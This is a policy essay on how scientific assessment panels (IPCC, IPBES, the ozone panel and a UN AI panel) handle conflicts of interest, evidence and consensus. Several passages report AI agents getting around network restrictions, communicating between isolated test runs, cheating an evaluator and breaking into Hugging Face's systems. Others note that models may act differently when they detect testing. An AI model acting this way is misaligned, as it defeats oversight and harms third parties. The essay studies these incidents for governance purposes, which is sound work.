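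Some cases fit neither category well. In May 2011 the IPCC announced a report on renewable energy with the headline that renewables could meet close to 80% of the world's energy needs by 2050. The figure came from the most optimistic of the scenarios the report examined in detail. Sven Teske, who co-wrote that scenario, worked for the campaign group Greenpeace and was a lead author of the chapter that assessed the scenario. He had no obvious financial gain, so under the IPCC's definition his position was closer to bias. But he would still have been helping to judge his own work even if the IPCC had added authors with other views. Many assessment authors do this, because panels choose people who have published on the subject. A simple rule would bar authors from writing or editing the passages that assess their own studies.

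In July 2026, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University questioned in Tech Policy Press whether the UN AI panel was biased. They observed that the preliminary report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They objected that the panel had not explained how it ranked its topics, so readers could not tell whether a topic was prominent because it mattered or because of who was on the panel. They did not question anyone's integrity.

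One person can also have both a bias and an interest. Bengio has warned publicly for several years about AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and he is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that develops what it considers a safer kind of AI. His concern is plainly sincere, and it is a bias in the IPCC's sense. But he also has an interest, because LawZero may find it easier to raise money if governments come to share his concern. That would be a poor reason to exclude one of the most knowledgeable people in the field, but somebody else should lead the drafting of any passage on whether the approach LawZero favours works.

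The policies of the IPCC, IPBES and the ozone panel cover only current interests. Whether this is enough for AI depends on what experts must disclose, because researchers move between companies and universities and often keep shares when they leave. The IPCC's disclosure form covers stock options as well as shares, which would catch most of these cases. Its policy excludes the prospect of a future job as too speculative, although a pending application counts.

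The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, from January 2026, argues that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts, and that the same position may be unacceptable on one study and desirable on another. The partnership, a network of science academies, therefore decides case by case instead of applying fixed rules, and relies heavily on the academy that nominated the person. Its premise is right, but a nominating academy has a reason to defend its own candidate. That would be a serious weakness on a panel where governments make some of the nominations.

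### Who rules on a conflict, and who gets to know

IPBES's *Conflict of interest policy and implementation procedures* takes much from the IPCC's policy, often word for word, but changes some important details. The ozone panel departed further from the IPCC's policy.

| Body | Who judges a declared interest | If a conflict cannot be resolved | Disclosure forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Working-group leaders for authors; a committee of IPCC leaders and two legal experts for top officials and for appeals | Exclusion, with rare exceptions that the committee must make public | Confidential, then destroyed |
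| IPBES | A committee of three bureau members, five regional members and a legal expert | Exclusion | Confidential, then destroyed |
| Ozone technology panel | The member and the co-chairs; if they cannot agree, a vote | Full or partial recusal from a defined area of work | Public |
| UN AI panel | The resolution names nobody | The resolution sets no rule | Required, but none public by July 2026 |

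In all three older bodies, colleagues or officials of the body judge most conflicts of interest. IPBES's committee is the most independent, because five of its nine members, one for each UN region, are chosen from member countries' nominees. The Safety Report's chair makes the final decision on who writes, so judging writers' interests naturally falls to him too. This is quick, but someone else would have to judge the chair's own interests.

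The ozone panel's procedure makes it hard to recuse a member. If consultation fails, three-quarters of the other members must vote to exclude that person from an area of work. On a panel of 20, for example, this takes 15 of the other 19, so five friendly colleagues could block it. Dismissing the member entirely takes only two-thirds of the panel, or 14 of the 20. An AI panel that copied the procedure would do better to let a simple majority, or an outside body, decide on recusal.

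Another rule that would suit AI better is the IPCC's exception for authors who have an unresolved conflict of interest but make a unique contribution. The committee may keep such an author if the conflict will not harm the report, but it must publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. IPBES has no such exception. An AI panel will probably need one at some point, because only a handful of people may understand how a particular model was trained.

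The other is the ozone panel's rule on commercial secrecy. Members may refuse to disclose an interest if doing so would reveal confidential business information, but they must say that they are refusing and then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. Many AI researchers have signed confidentiality agreements, so this rule would often apply. It lets them serve without breaking an agreement and stops them from influencing passages related to the undisclosed interest.

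IPBES justifies confidentiality by the need to respect experts' privacy and reputations. The concern is fair, because publication would put volunteers' finances and those of their families on a public website. But the ozone panel shows that publication is workable. The Ozone Secretariat posts members' signed declarations online. In one, Marta Pizano, who co-chairs both the panel and its methyl bromide committee, states that she is a consultant who often works for the agencies that help countries carry out the treaty, and that she has been involved with methyl bromide users. A government that disagrees with the committee can read this and decide how much weight to give it.

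### Pesticide-company scientists and the pollination assessment

IPBES faced a dispute over industry authors before it had a permanent conflict-of-interest policy. It had accepted scientists from Bayer and Syngenta as authors for its first major assessment, on pollinators and food production. Both companies made neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that many researchers suspected of harming bees. In December 2014 three researchers objected in the journal *Nature* and called for stricter rules on authors. According to IISD's summary, IPBES replied in a note that an assessment can be strong as long as relevant experts help write and review it, which would guard against bias. An interim conflict policy was already in force, and the member governments adopted the permanent one in January 2015.

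Governments approved the assessment's summary in February 2016. Syngenta's scientist, Helen Thompson, was one of about a dozen lead authors on the chapter that covered pesticides and other causes of change in pollinator populations. The assessment nevertheless reported evidence that neonicotinoids, at levels found in real fields, harmed the survival and reproduction of wild pollinators. It described the evidence on managed honeybee colonies as conflicting.

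The first of these findings was unwelcome to the companies, which shows that their scientists did not stop the assessment from criticising the products. The second was more comfortable for them, and outsiders cannot know whether it would have read differently without a Syngenta employee among the authors. Independent studies of honeybees had conflicting results at the time, so the wording was defensible. But IPBES had to defend the author list as well as the science, and it could have avoided some of this by having others write the pesticide passages and the company scientists review them.

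### Why industry engineers helped with ozone

The ozone technology panel relied on industry engineers much more than IPBES did, mostly with good results. Governments had already agreed to cut the chemicals, so the engineers had to work out how quickly factories could replace them. Many worked for companies that bought chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and had no stake in selling them. Electronics manufacturers, for example, used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. Engineers from rival firms compared methods and found that many boards needed no cleaning if the factory changed its soldering. Anyone who said that CFCs were irreplaceable for a particular use faced colleagues who had replaced them, and a factory could test the claim by trying the alternative. By 1992 Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, had stopped using CFC-113.

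Methyl bromide, which growers used on crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, was a harder case. Under a 1997 rule, a government could ask for an exemption from the phase-out if growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and would otherwise suffer serious market disruption. Economic feasibility depends on local soil, pests and prices, and the growers who wanted to keep the chemical held much of that information. A rival could hardly contradict them about the costs on their own farms. The methyl bromide committee had to judge many of these requests largely from what the applicants submitted.

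At the emergency meeting of March 2004, governments allowed the United States critical uses of methyl bromide in 2005 equal to about 35% of its 1991 level, although developed countries were supposed to phase it out that year. The treaty had limited developed countries to 30% in the previous two years. The sociologist Brian Gareau argued in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that concern for growers' competitive position had displaced the precaution applied to CFCs. But governments negotiated the final amounts, so the experts are not mainly to blame. Their advice was vulnerable mainly because the exemption test depended on information that the applicants supplied.

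Later in 2004 the parties revised the committee's working procedures, and exemptions then shrank. The last exemption for American growers covered 2016. The parties were slow to settle the wider rules on conflicts of interest. They first set terms of reference for the technology panel in 1989 but adopted detailed recusal guidelines only in 2012, after sending a draft back to the panel for revision, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*.

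The knowledge companies bring to an AI panel would be more like the growers' than the electronics engineers'. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, and governments have not agreed on a goal that would give companies a reason to look for solutions together. Rival developers could contradict each other, as the electronics firms did, which would help with questions such as whether a particular safeguard is practical. It would help less with whether the whole industry needs stricter rules, because the rivals share an interest there.

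### Company employees on the UN AI panel

Six members, or 15% of the panel, hold senior posts at technology companies or at a bank that develops AI. Four of them have their main jobs at large US technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce and also a professor at Stanford. The other two are Neznamov at the bank, Sberbank, and Román Orús, a co-founder of the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. A few other panel members run or have co-founded smaller firms.

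In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres presented the list of members and described them as "independent of any government, company, or institution". Employers have no right to instruct them, but members from companies still depend on those employers for a salary and, in many cases, shares. Oweke writes that governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from the big technology companies, even while they disagreed about how independent it should be of governments. He also notes that some of the four companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. Even an honest member from such a company might hesitate to sign a finding that would anger their employer.

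The limit of two members per affiliation keeps one company from dominating the panel, but it doesn't limit how many seats companies can hold in total. Twenty companies with two employees each could fill all 40 seats.

A panel that is balanced as a whole can also have unbalanced chapters. Four company employees on a panel of 40 make up 10% of it, but one of them in a drafting group of six makes up 17%, and two make up 33%. If the panel drew a group of six at random, the group would have about a 49% chance of including at least one of the four and about a 10% chance of including two or more. With ten such groups, one on average would include at least two. Real groups aren't random, and company employees are likely to end up together in the chapters on what the newest systems can do, because they know most about those systems. Their employers also have the most at stake in those chapters. The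 panel therefore has to check the balance of each chapter.

A fixed limit per group would need the same care. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. That is 15% of a group of 20, but half of a group of six. A limit of one in six, with nobody from industry leading the group, would work better for small groups. The Initiative also proposed a separate industry council to keep the panel up to date on new developments and risks, and a second council for civil society. An industry council can pass on what companies know without giving them a vote on findings, much as reviewers do for the Safety Report.

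The UN and its telecommunications agency, the ITU, have since brought executives together in another forum, the AI for Good Global Commission. They set its first meeting for 8 July 2026, and its members include the chief executive of Amazon, according to the news site Common Dreams. Its co-chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. The commission is separate from the panel, but the ITU also supplies staff to the panel's secretariat, and Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the panel. The panel could reduce any suspicion by publishing all its contacts with the commission.

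The September brief on the Hugging Face breach shows why a panel needs recusal rules before it starts to write. The brief examined how OpenAI's agents behaved, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. Under the ozone panel's rules, a member employed by Microsoft would have had to disclose that interest, and colleagues could have asked the member to answer technical questions but stay out of decisions about the text. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, so their employees would have had the opposite interest. The resolution contains no rule for either situation.

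In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticised the brief on different grounds in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argued that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model, and had looked for technical fixes when existing liability law would do. This is a little unfair, since the panel traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment" and discussed liability. But how much attention a brief gives to liability depends partly on who drafts it. Most of the panel's members are computer scientists, and none of their official biographies mentions expertise in liability law. The resolution allows the panel to consult outside experts informally, so it could have sought that expertise for a single brief.

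### The dispute over donors

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged on 25 September 2026, four days after the brief came out, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN's general position, set out in the FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help to keep the panel's advice impartial. Acknowledging conflicts is consistent with that position, because the resolution requires members to disclose their conflicts and so assumes that some will have them. The acknowledgement does not show that a donor influenced a finding, but it makes the missing steps more urgent, because disclosure achieves little if nobody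 is responsible for acting on it.

Some ties between members and such donors are public. LawZero announced in June 2025 that its donors included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A conflict committee would probably treat the two differently. An investor in Anthropic could gain financially from a report that damaged a competitor, whereas the foundation received no shares for its grant to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. The committee would also have to consider whether Bengio or LawZero could gain from pleasing either donor. Reasonable people could disagree about the answer, so a committee should decide and give its reasons, rather than leaving the judgment to a newspaper or the member concerned.

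In July, two months before Ahmed's article, Tucker, Dignum and their colleagues had asked the panel for most of what was missing: full declarations from every member, a standing conflict committee, recusal rules and balanced author teams. They compared practice at other bodies, from the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable public database of declarations, to the IPCC, which keeps its forms confidential, and recommended the more open approach. The ozone technology panel, which they did not mention, is an even better precedent, because it is a UN treaty body that publishes declarations and still recruits people from industry. If the UN AI panel did the same, and each report named who had drafted each chapter and who had recused themselves, a government that doubted a member could check whether that member had worked on the finding it disliked.

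## Deciding which evidence to admit

A panel whose members have no conflicts of interest may still cite studies by people who do. It therefore needs rules on which sources its authors may use, who checks them and how much weight each one gets. The older panels start from peer review, in which independent experts judge a paper before a journal publishes it, but this filter excludes too much evidence on AI. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) reported after a meeting of specialists that peer-reviewed research is preferable for rigour, but that insisting on it would rule out the most current information, which AI companies hold.

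### What the older panels accept

The IPCC prefers peer-reviewed work but has never relied on it alone. *Physical and economic bias in climate change research* (Bjurström and Polk, 2011) analysed the references in the IPCC's 2001 assessment. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references on physical science, 59% of those on impacts and adaptation, and only 36% of those on cutting emissions. Much of the rest was grey literature, such as government and industry reports. IPCC authors need it because the cost of a power station or the details of a city's flood plan may never appear in a journal.

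The IPCC's procedure for such sources works as follows:

1. The authors of a chapter look first for peer-reviewed literature.
2. If they need another source, they judge its quality and validity before using it. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources for science. Blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications of results are not acceptable at all.
3. If the public cannot obtain the source, the authors send a copy to the working group's support staff. For a source in another language, they add a summary in English.
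4. During the review, the working group's co-chairs give the copy to any reviewer who asks for it.
5. Review editors, who check how authors respond to comments, help them apply these rules consistently.
6. The authors put every source in the reference list, and the secretariat keeps the non-public ones in case someone later alleges an error.

The IPCC tightened these rules after an outside review in 2010, which followed an error about Himalayan glaciers that authors had taken from a campaign group's report. The reviewers also wanted the IPCC to flag grey sources, but it lists all sources together, so readers have to look up each reference to see what kind it is.

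An AI panel could adopt the steps on access almost unchanged. A company that wanted the panel to use an unpublished test would have to let reviewers see it. But the ban on blogs would do harm, because AI researchers often publish serious work on their own websites. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, posted its study of the length of tasks models can complete on its website in March 2025, and the peer-reviewed version is dated 2026. An AI panel would do better to judge a source by its methods and data than by where it appeared.

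IPBES also admits indigenous and local knowledge, which people gain by living from a particular forest, coast or pasture and often pass on by word of mouth. Under an approach its plenary adopted in 2017, IPBES invites communities to contribute, and its authors discuss plans and drafts with knowledge holders in workshops. Communities must give free, prior and informed consent before authors use the knowledge they are given. The 2019 IPBES global assessment reported that 72% of the indicators these communities themselves use to track nature were getting worse.

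The nearest equivalent for AI is the experience of people who use it in places where few researchers work. The UN panel's preliminary report acknowledges that evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. It also cites a study of machine translation for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides". A Tigrinya-speaking nurse would have noticed the error at once. Workshops like those of IPBES could collect such cases, which would show that a failure happens but not how often.

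The UK government set a loose rule for the Safety Report in the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The report may use sources that have not been peer reviewed, including preprints, but it should use "only high-quality sources" and be open about their limits. The January 2025 edition listed signs of quality, including clear methods, frankness about limitations, and influence in the field. Influence is a risky sign of quality in AI, because the largest companies can make almost any paper influential.

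Admission rules also don't help with good studies that the panel never finds. Al Khourdajie (2025) reports in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* that the number of studies the IPCC cites, relative to the size of the indexed climate literature, fell from 60% in its first assessment to about 15% in its sixth. Some of that drop may come from choosing studies well. But the less of the literature a panel cites, the more its conclusions depend on how it searched, so it should publish its search methods and let outsiders suggest what it missed. AI tools can speed up the search, but Al Khourdajie warns that they cannot yet judge a study's quality and sometimes misrepresent their sources.

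### Evidence from the companies under assessment

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its preliminary report that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess. The panel used rising test scores on the preceding page to show how fast AI was improving.

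Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that many of the panel's claims about capabilities came from developers or organisations close to them. They argued that a panel could not call developers' self-assessment a structural weakness and then rely on it without saying how it corrected for the problem.

They are right that the panel did not explain this, but "close to developers" covers very different cases. One of their examples, the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, comes from METR, which chose the tasks, measured how long people needed for them and ran the models itself. METR depends on companies mainly for access to models. The panel's figures for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, come from Scale AI, which sells training data to developers.

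FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, is a more awkward case. The panel cites the research group Epoch AI in reporting that the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to create the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch AI made this public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. The trend is hardly in doubt, because OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems and many other results also show fast progress in mathematics. But the panel did not mention who had paid for the test, which a sceptical government would want to know.

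The panel also cited developers directly, using two of Anthropic's web pages to support its statement that companies set their own risk thresholds without external verification. A company's website is the best evidence of what its policy says, but poor evidence of whether the policy works. Because a source's strength depends on the claim it supports, a panel cannot decide what to admit simply by sorting sources into good and bad.

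A United Nations press release made the evidence sound firmer than it was. In it, Amandeep Singh Gill, the envoy who coordinates the panel's secretariat, said that the realities in the preliminary report, such as displaced workers and wider inequality, were now "independently verified". The panel reviews other people's studies and has no mandate to repeat them.

### Labels, replication, access and weighting

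The Safety Report labels evidence from companies. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on every reference published by an AI company and every preprint with at least half its authors at for-profit AI companies. The asterisk also appears beside the citation number in the text. Of the first 93 references, 22 (24%) have an asterisk, including the Scale AI results that the UN panel cites without a label.

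The label has gaps. The 50% rule covers only preprints, so a company's paper can lose its asterisk once a conference accepts it. A well-known 2022 paper by OpenAI researchers on training models to follow instructions has no asterisk. A Google DeepMind web page that the rule should cover also lacks one, probably because of an oversight. The asterisk doesn't reflect funding either, so it would not show OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. A more useful label would show who designed a test, who ran it, who paid for it and who could have stopped publication.

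The asterisk is not a sign of bias in favour of AI. One marked study, by researchers at Apple, found that "reasoning" models fail on problems above a certain complexity. Apple was behind its rivals in building such models, so it may have had an interest in showing their weaknesses. Developers can also gain from alarming results. In an October article, Tucker and colleagues argued that reports of startling behaviour by AI agents help hype the models. A panel therefore can't assume that a company's result is trustworthy just because it seems to embarrass the industry.

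Replication is a better check, and it takes fairly few resources for released models. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong. They also cite a study that found signs that models had memorised a popular programming test, with up to 35% word-for-word overlap between their output and the test problems. Whoever repeats a test must record the exact version of the model, since companies change and withdraw models within months.

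Outsiders can replicate little on an unreleased model without access to it. Even for released models, asking questions and reading the answers may not be enough. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need to examine a model's internal workings and the documents on how its developer built it. The UN panel cites the paper and makes the same point about methods for detecting dishonesty inside a model. A developer that sets the terms of access can withdraw it after a bad result. An evaluator's findings deserve more weight if the evaluator had a right to publish them without the developer's approval.

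A sensible weighting rule would also treat evidence of danger and evidence of safety differently, because one demonstration can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but no single test can prove that it is unable to. When Anthropic wrote that its Mythos model had found old flaws in widely used software, the software's maintainers could check, and Mozilla published its own account of fixing flaws in its Firefox browser with the model's help. When a company reports that a model failed a test of a dangerous ability, it may have run other tests that it did not publish.

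Suppose an unsafe model passes a certain kind of safety test half the time. If the developer runs one test and must publish the result, a pass is modest evidence of safety. If the developer can run five independent tests and publish only the best result, it will have a pass to publish 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), so a pass is almost no evidence of safety. A panel could therefore give full weight to a developer's safety result only if the developer had announced the test beforehand or an outsider had run it.

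### How air samples exposed hidden CFC-11

Members of the Montreal Protocol also report on themselves, declaring each year how much of each controlled chemical their countries produce and consume. CFC-11 was once common in insulating foam, and the treaty required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. According to their reports, CFC-11 production had been close to zero since 2006.

Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had another source of information, their own measurements of CFC-11 in the air at remote sites around the world. A separate international network also measures it. From these measurements, scientists can work out emissions without asking any government. If *B* is the amount in the atmosphere, Δ*B* its change over a year and *τ* the average time a molecule survives, then emissions are roughly Δ*B* + *B*/*τ*. For CFC-11, *τ* is about 50 years,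 so an atmosphere holding 100 units would lose about two a year. If the measured amount falls by only one, emissions must have added about one.

In May 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, but that the decline had then slowed by about half. They considered whether old foam and refrigerators might be leaking faster, or whether changes in the winds might be carrying less of the gas up to where sunlight destroys it. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a new northern source. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants, which pointed to eastern Asia. The team estimated that emissions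 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although the winds might account for up to half of that increase. Unreported production was the most likely explanation.

In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam. The following year Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*). They could not locate the rest, partly because few stations are close enough to other industrial regions. China stepped up enforcement, and in 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, roughly to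 their level before the increase.

The measurements were useful because they did not depend on the honesty of any government or factory, but they were slow. More than five years passed between the start of the increase and the first paper.

### What an independent measurement of AI would need

CFC-11 gas escapes from the factory, so the manufacturer cannot keep outsiders from detecting it. Some evidence about AI is also available without the developer's cooperation. Anyone can test a released model, and outsiders can roughly estimate a company's computing power from satellite images of its data centres. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, they left traces on computers that OpenAI did not own. An AI panel could ask companies that suffer such intrusions, and the cloud providers that host them, to keep and share their records. An unreleased model that stays inside its developer's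 network leaves almost nothing for outsiders to measure, so evaluators would need a legal right of access to it.

Scientists could estimate emissions of CFC-11 from its concentration in the atmosphere because they knew how long it survives there. No comparable theory connects computing power, or a count of incidents, to danger. If the number of recorded incidents doubles, AI agents may have become less safe, or people may be using twice as many of them. To tell the difference, an assessor needs to know how many tasks the agents carried out, and the companies hold that number. Requiring them to report it to a public body would probably improve the evidence more than another incident database would.

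Assessing AI risk also requires a long record of results from the same tests. This is difficult because, as the UN panel notes, models get almost perfect scores on a growing number of tests. Evaluators could run an old test and its replacement side by side for a year, as weather services do when they replace a thermometer. They would also have to keep the questions secret so that developers could not train models on them.

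Some AI models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem that chemists don't face when they measure CFC-11 in an air sample. Evaluators would therefore also need to examine how models behave in ordinary use, while protecting users' privacy. The UN panel reports that developers have no common standard for analysing data from ordinary use.

The UN panel's mandate does not allow it to make measurements itself, but it could assess measurements made by others. Public agencies and universities run the ozone monitoring stations, and the ozone scientists' panel assesses their results. National AI safety institutes could make the measurements for AI, ideally with at least two of them repeating the most important ones. The UN panel already lists gaps in the evidence, and it could add which measurement would fill each gap and who would have to provide access.

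### Cut-off dates and quick reports

Every assessment has a date after which its authors stop adding evidence, so that reviewers can check a stable text. The IPCC's three main reports of 2021 and 2022 each came out about six months after that date. This delay hardly matters for the climate, which warms by about 0.01°C in six months at the recent rate of about 0.2°C per decade.

For AI, the same delay can make a figure badly wrong. METR measures the length of a task by how long skilled people need to complete it. On 20 November 2026 it reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of the tasks, largely in software, that models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a report comes out *L* months after its cut-off and the doubling time is *D* months, its figure is too low by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*).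 A six-month delay gives 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, so if models could handle 27-hour tasks on the day of publication, the report would give a figure of about eight and a half hours.

This illustration assumes a steady trend. The UN panel's July report gave a doubling time of four to seven months, and at that rate the same delay would mean a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. Evidence on jobs or schools goes out of date much more slowly, so a single cut-off for the whole report makes little sense. Authors could close most chapters early for review, then update a short list of fast-changing figures just before publication and date each one.

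The Safety Report's cut-offs are much closer to publication than the IPCC's. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used evidence published before December 2025 for a report that appeared about two months later, in February. At METR's rate of growth, a figure could still be about 1.5 times too low by publication. Important results can also appear in that short time. The January 2025 edition closed on 5 December 2024, and about two weeks later OpenAI announced striking results for a new model, o3, so Bengio added a note about them at the front of the report.

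The Safety Report's key updates and the UN panel's briefs come out sooner than full reports, but the published records show that they get much less review.

| Product | Cut-off or latest main evidence | Published | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC report on physical science | Papers accepted by 31 January 2021 | 9 August 2021 | Experts and governments on successive drafts, then line-by-line approval of the summary |
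| Safety Report, second edition | Before December 2025 | February 2026 | Specialists on early drafts; then national advisers, senior advisers, 18 companies and about 30 civil-society groups |
| First key update | At least September 2025 | October 2025 | Technical feedback from national advisers; five other people thanked for comments |
| Second key update | No single date | 25 November 2025 | Three people thanked for comments; further contributors listed by Australia |
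| UN panel's September brief | At least 26 August 2026 | 21 September 2026 | The panel itself; no outside review announced |

Bengio and colleagues thanked three people for their comments on the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), but the Australian government's page on the update also lists four Australian organisations as contributors. Readers should be able to learn who checked a document from a single source.

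Quick updates can also confuse people who read only the headline figures. The October 2025 update said that models could complete some programming tasks that take people more than two hours. Four months later, the full edition said about half an hour. The second figure was lower because it was for tasks that models could complete "reliably", while the first required success half the time. A team that publishes several times a year should keep to one measure, or print both each time.

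The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI moved even faster with its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to the panel's page for the brief, between May and July 2026 OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The brief draws on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's report both appeared on 26 August, and the brief followed 26 days later, in time for the world leaders' week at the UN.

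These sources were better than the usual mix because Hugging Face, the victim, had its own records and METR was an outside investigator. But METR presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation to study what had happened inside the company. OpenAI's account had also changed. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. If the panel had published in July, it might have repeated the first explanation, so waiting a few weeks for METR's investigation was probably worth it.

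More review would have helped with how the brief used the agents' own writing. Tucker and colleagues objected to the panel's statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. They argued that what the agents wrote shows only what output was plausible given the training data and the context. That probably undervalues the agents' writing, since a model's written reasoning can help predict what it does next. But the panel had warned in July that such reasoning is useful only if it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. Records of what the agents did are stronger evidence than their explanations, and a reviewer could have asked the panel to distinguish between the two.

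The panel promised to post later versions of the unedited brief at the same address, with the earlier ones listed below. This is good because it lets readers see what changed. But the panel set no deadline for a reviewed version, and ministers and journalists received the unedited text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had suggested a fuller procedure, in which a working group would release a quick report as a preliminary draft and finalize it after consulting a wider committee of experts. The panel could do this without a new mandate, since it is already allowed to consult outside experts informally. A fixed date for the final version, perhaps two months after the first, would give critics a reason to send corrections to the panel as well as to the press.

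## Reaching a joint judgement without hiding disagreement

Once a panel has decided which evidence to accept, its authors have to agree on what that evidence shows. In the IPCC, a chapter's dozen or more lead authors do this mostly through discussion. They divide up the topics, read the literature, write a draft, and meet several times over two or three years to revise it in response to reviewers' comments. For each main finding, they judge how strong and how consistent the evidence is, and choose a term to express their confidence in the finding. They don't normally vote. An author who objects to a sentence argues until colleagues change it or she decides she can accept it.

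Requiring authors to agree on a finding removes many mistakes, because each claim has to survive objections from people who know the subject. It can also narrow the finding. Suppose, with invented figures, that three authors are estimating how far the sea could rise. One considers 20 to 60 cm plausible, another 30 to 80 cm, and the third 40 to 150 cm. Only the values from 40 to 60 cm are plausible to all three. If they publish that range, readers won't learn that one author considered a rise of 150 cm plausible. The range that at least one of them finds plausible, 20 to 150 cm, is more than six times as wide.

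Groups also drift towards the first number anyone mentions, or the number in the previous report. The IPCC's 2010 guidance to authors warns about both habits. It suggests, but doesn't require, that each member of a team write down their own view of the uncertainty before the discussion starts. The IPCC doesn't publish what individuals wrote.

### The ice sheet missing from the 2007 range

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres. In 2001 the IPCC expected it to stay stable until 2100, and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it might break up after that. In early 2002 the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, disintegrated within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. No ice-sheet model could reproduce this. When the IPCC wrote its next report, it knew that the models lacked something important but had nothing to put in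 their place.

The IPCC (2007) gave a range of 18 to 59 cm for sea-level rise by the 2090s, assuming that the recent speed-up in ice flow would continue to add the same amount each year. It also calculated what would happen if the flow increased in line with global temperature. That would have added 10 to 20 cm to the upper limits, taking the highest to about 76 cm. The IPCC printed this calculation in the chapter and mentioned it in the summary, but kept it out of the main range because it could not say how likely this outcome was. It also dropped the long-term estimate for West Antarctica from its 2001 report.

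The top of the published range therefore fell from 88 cm in 2001 to 59 cm in 2007, just after scientists had learned that they understood the ice less well than they had thought. The IPCC explained that the ranges would have been similar if the 2001 report had treated uncertainties in the same way. That is fair for the processes the range included, but few people who looked only at the table would have guessed that the range left out one of the largest uncertainties.

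In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) criticised the IPCC's emphasis on agreement. Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist, had been a lead author of several IPCC reports. He and his colleagues argued that consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then fix on the number given for it. Governments now accepted the basic science, so the paper argued that they needed to hear about extreme possibilities more than they needed further agreement. It suggested that the IPCC could have drawn on evidence from warm periods in the distant past, or asked specialists for their own probabilities. Oppenheimer told Peck (2007), in *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, that a consensus tends to leave out whatever people disagree on, which may be "the most important thing of all".

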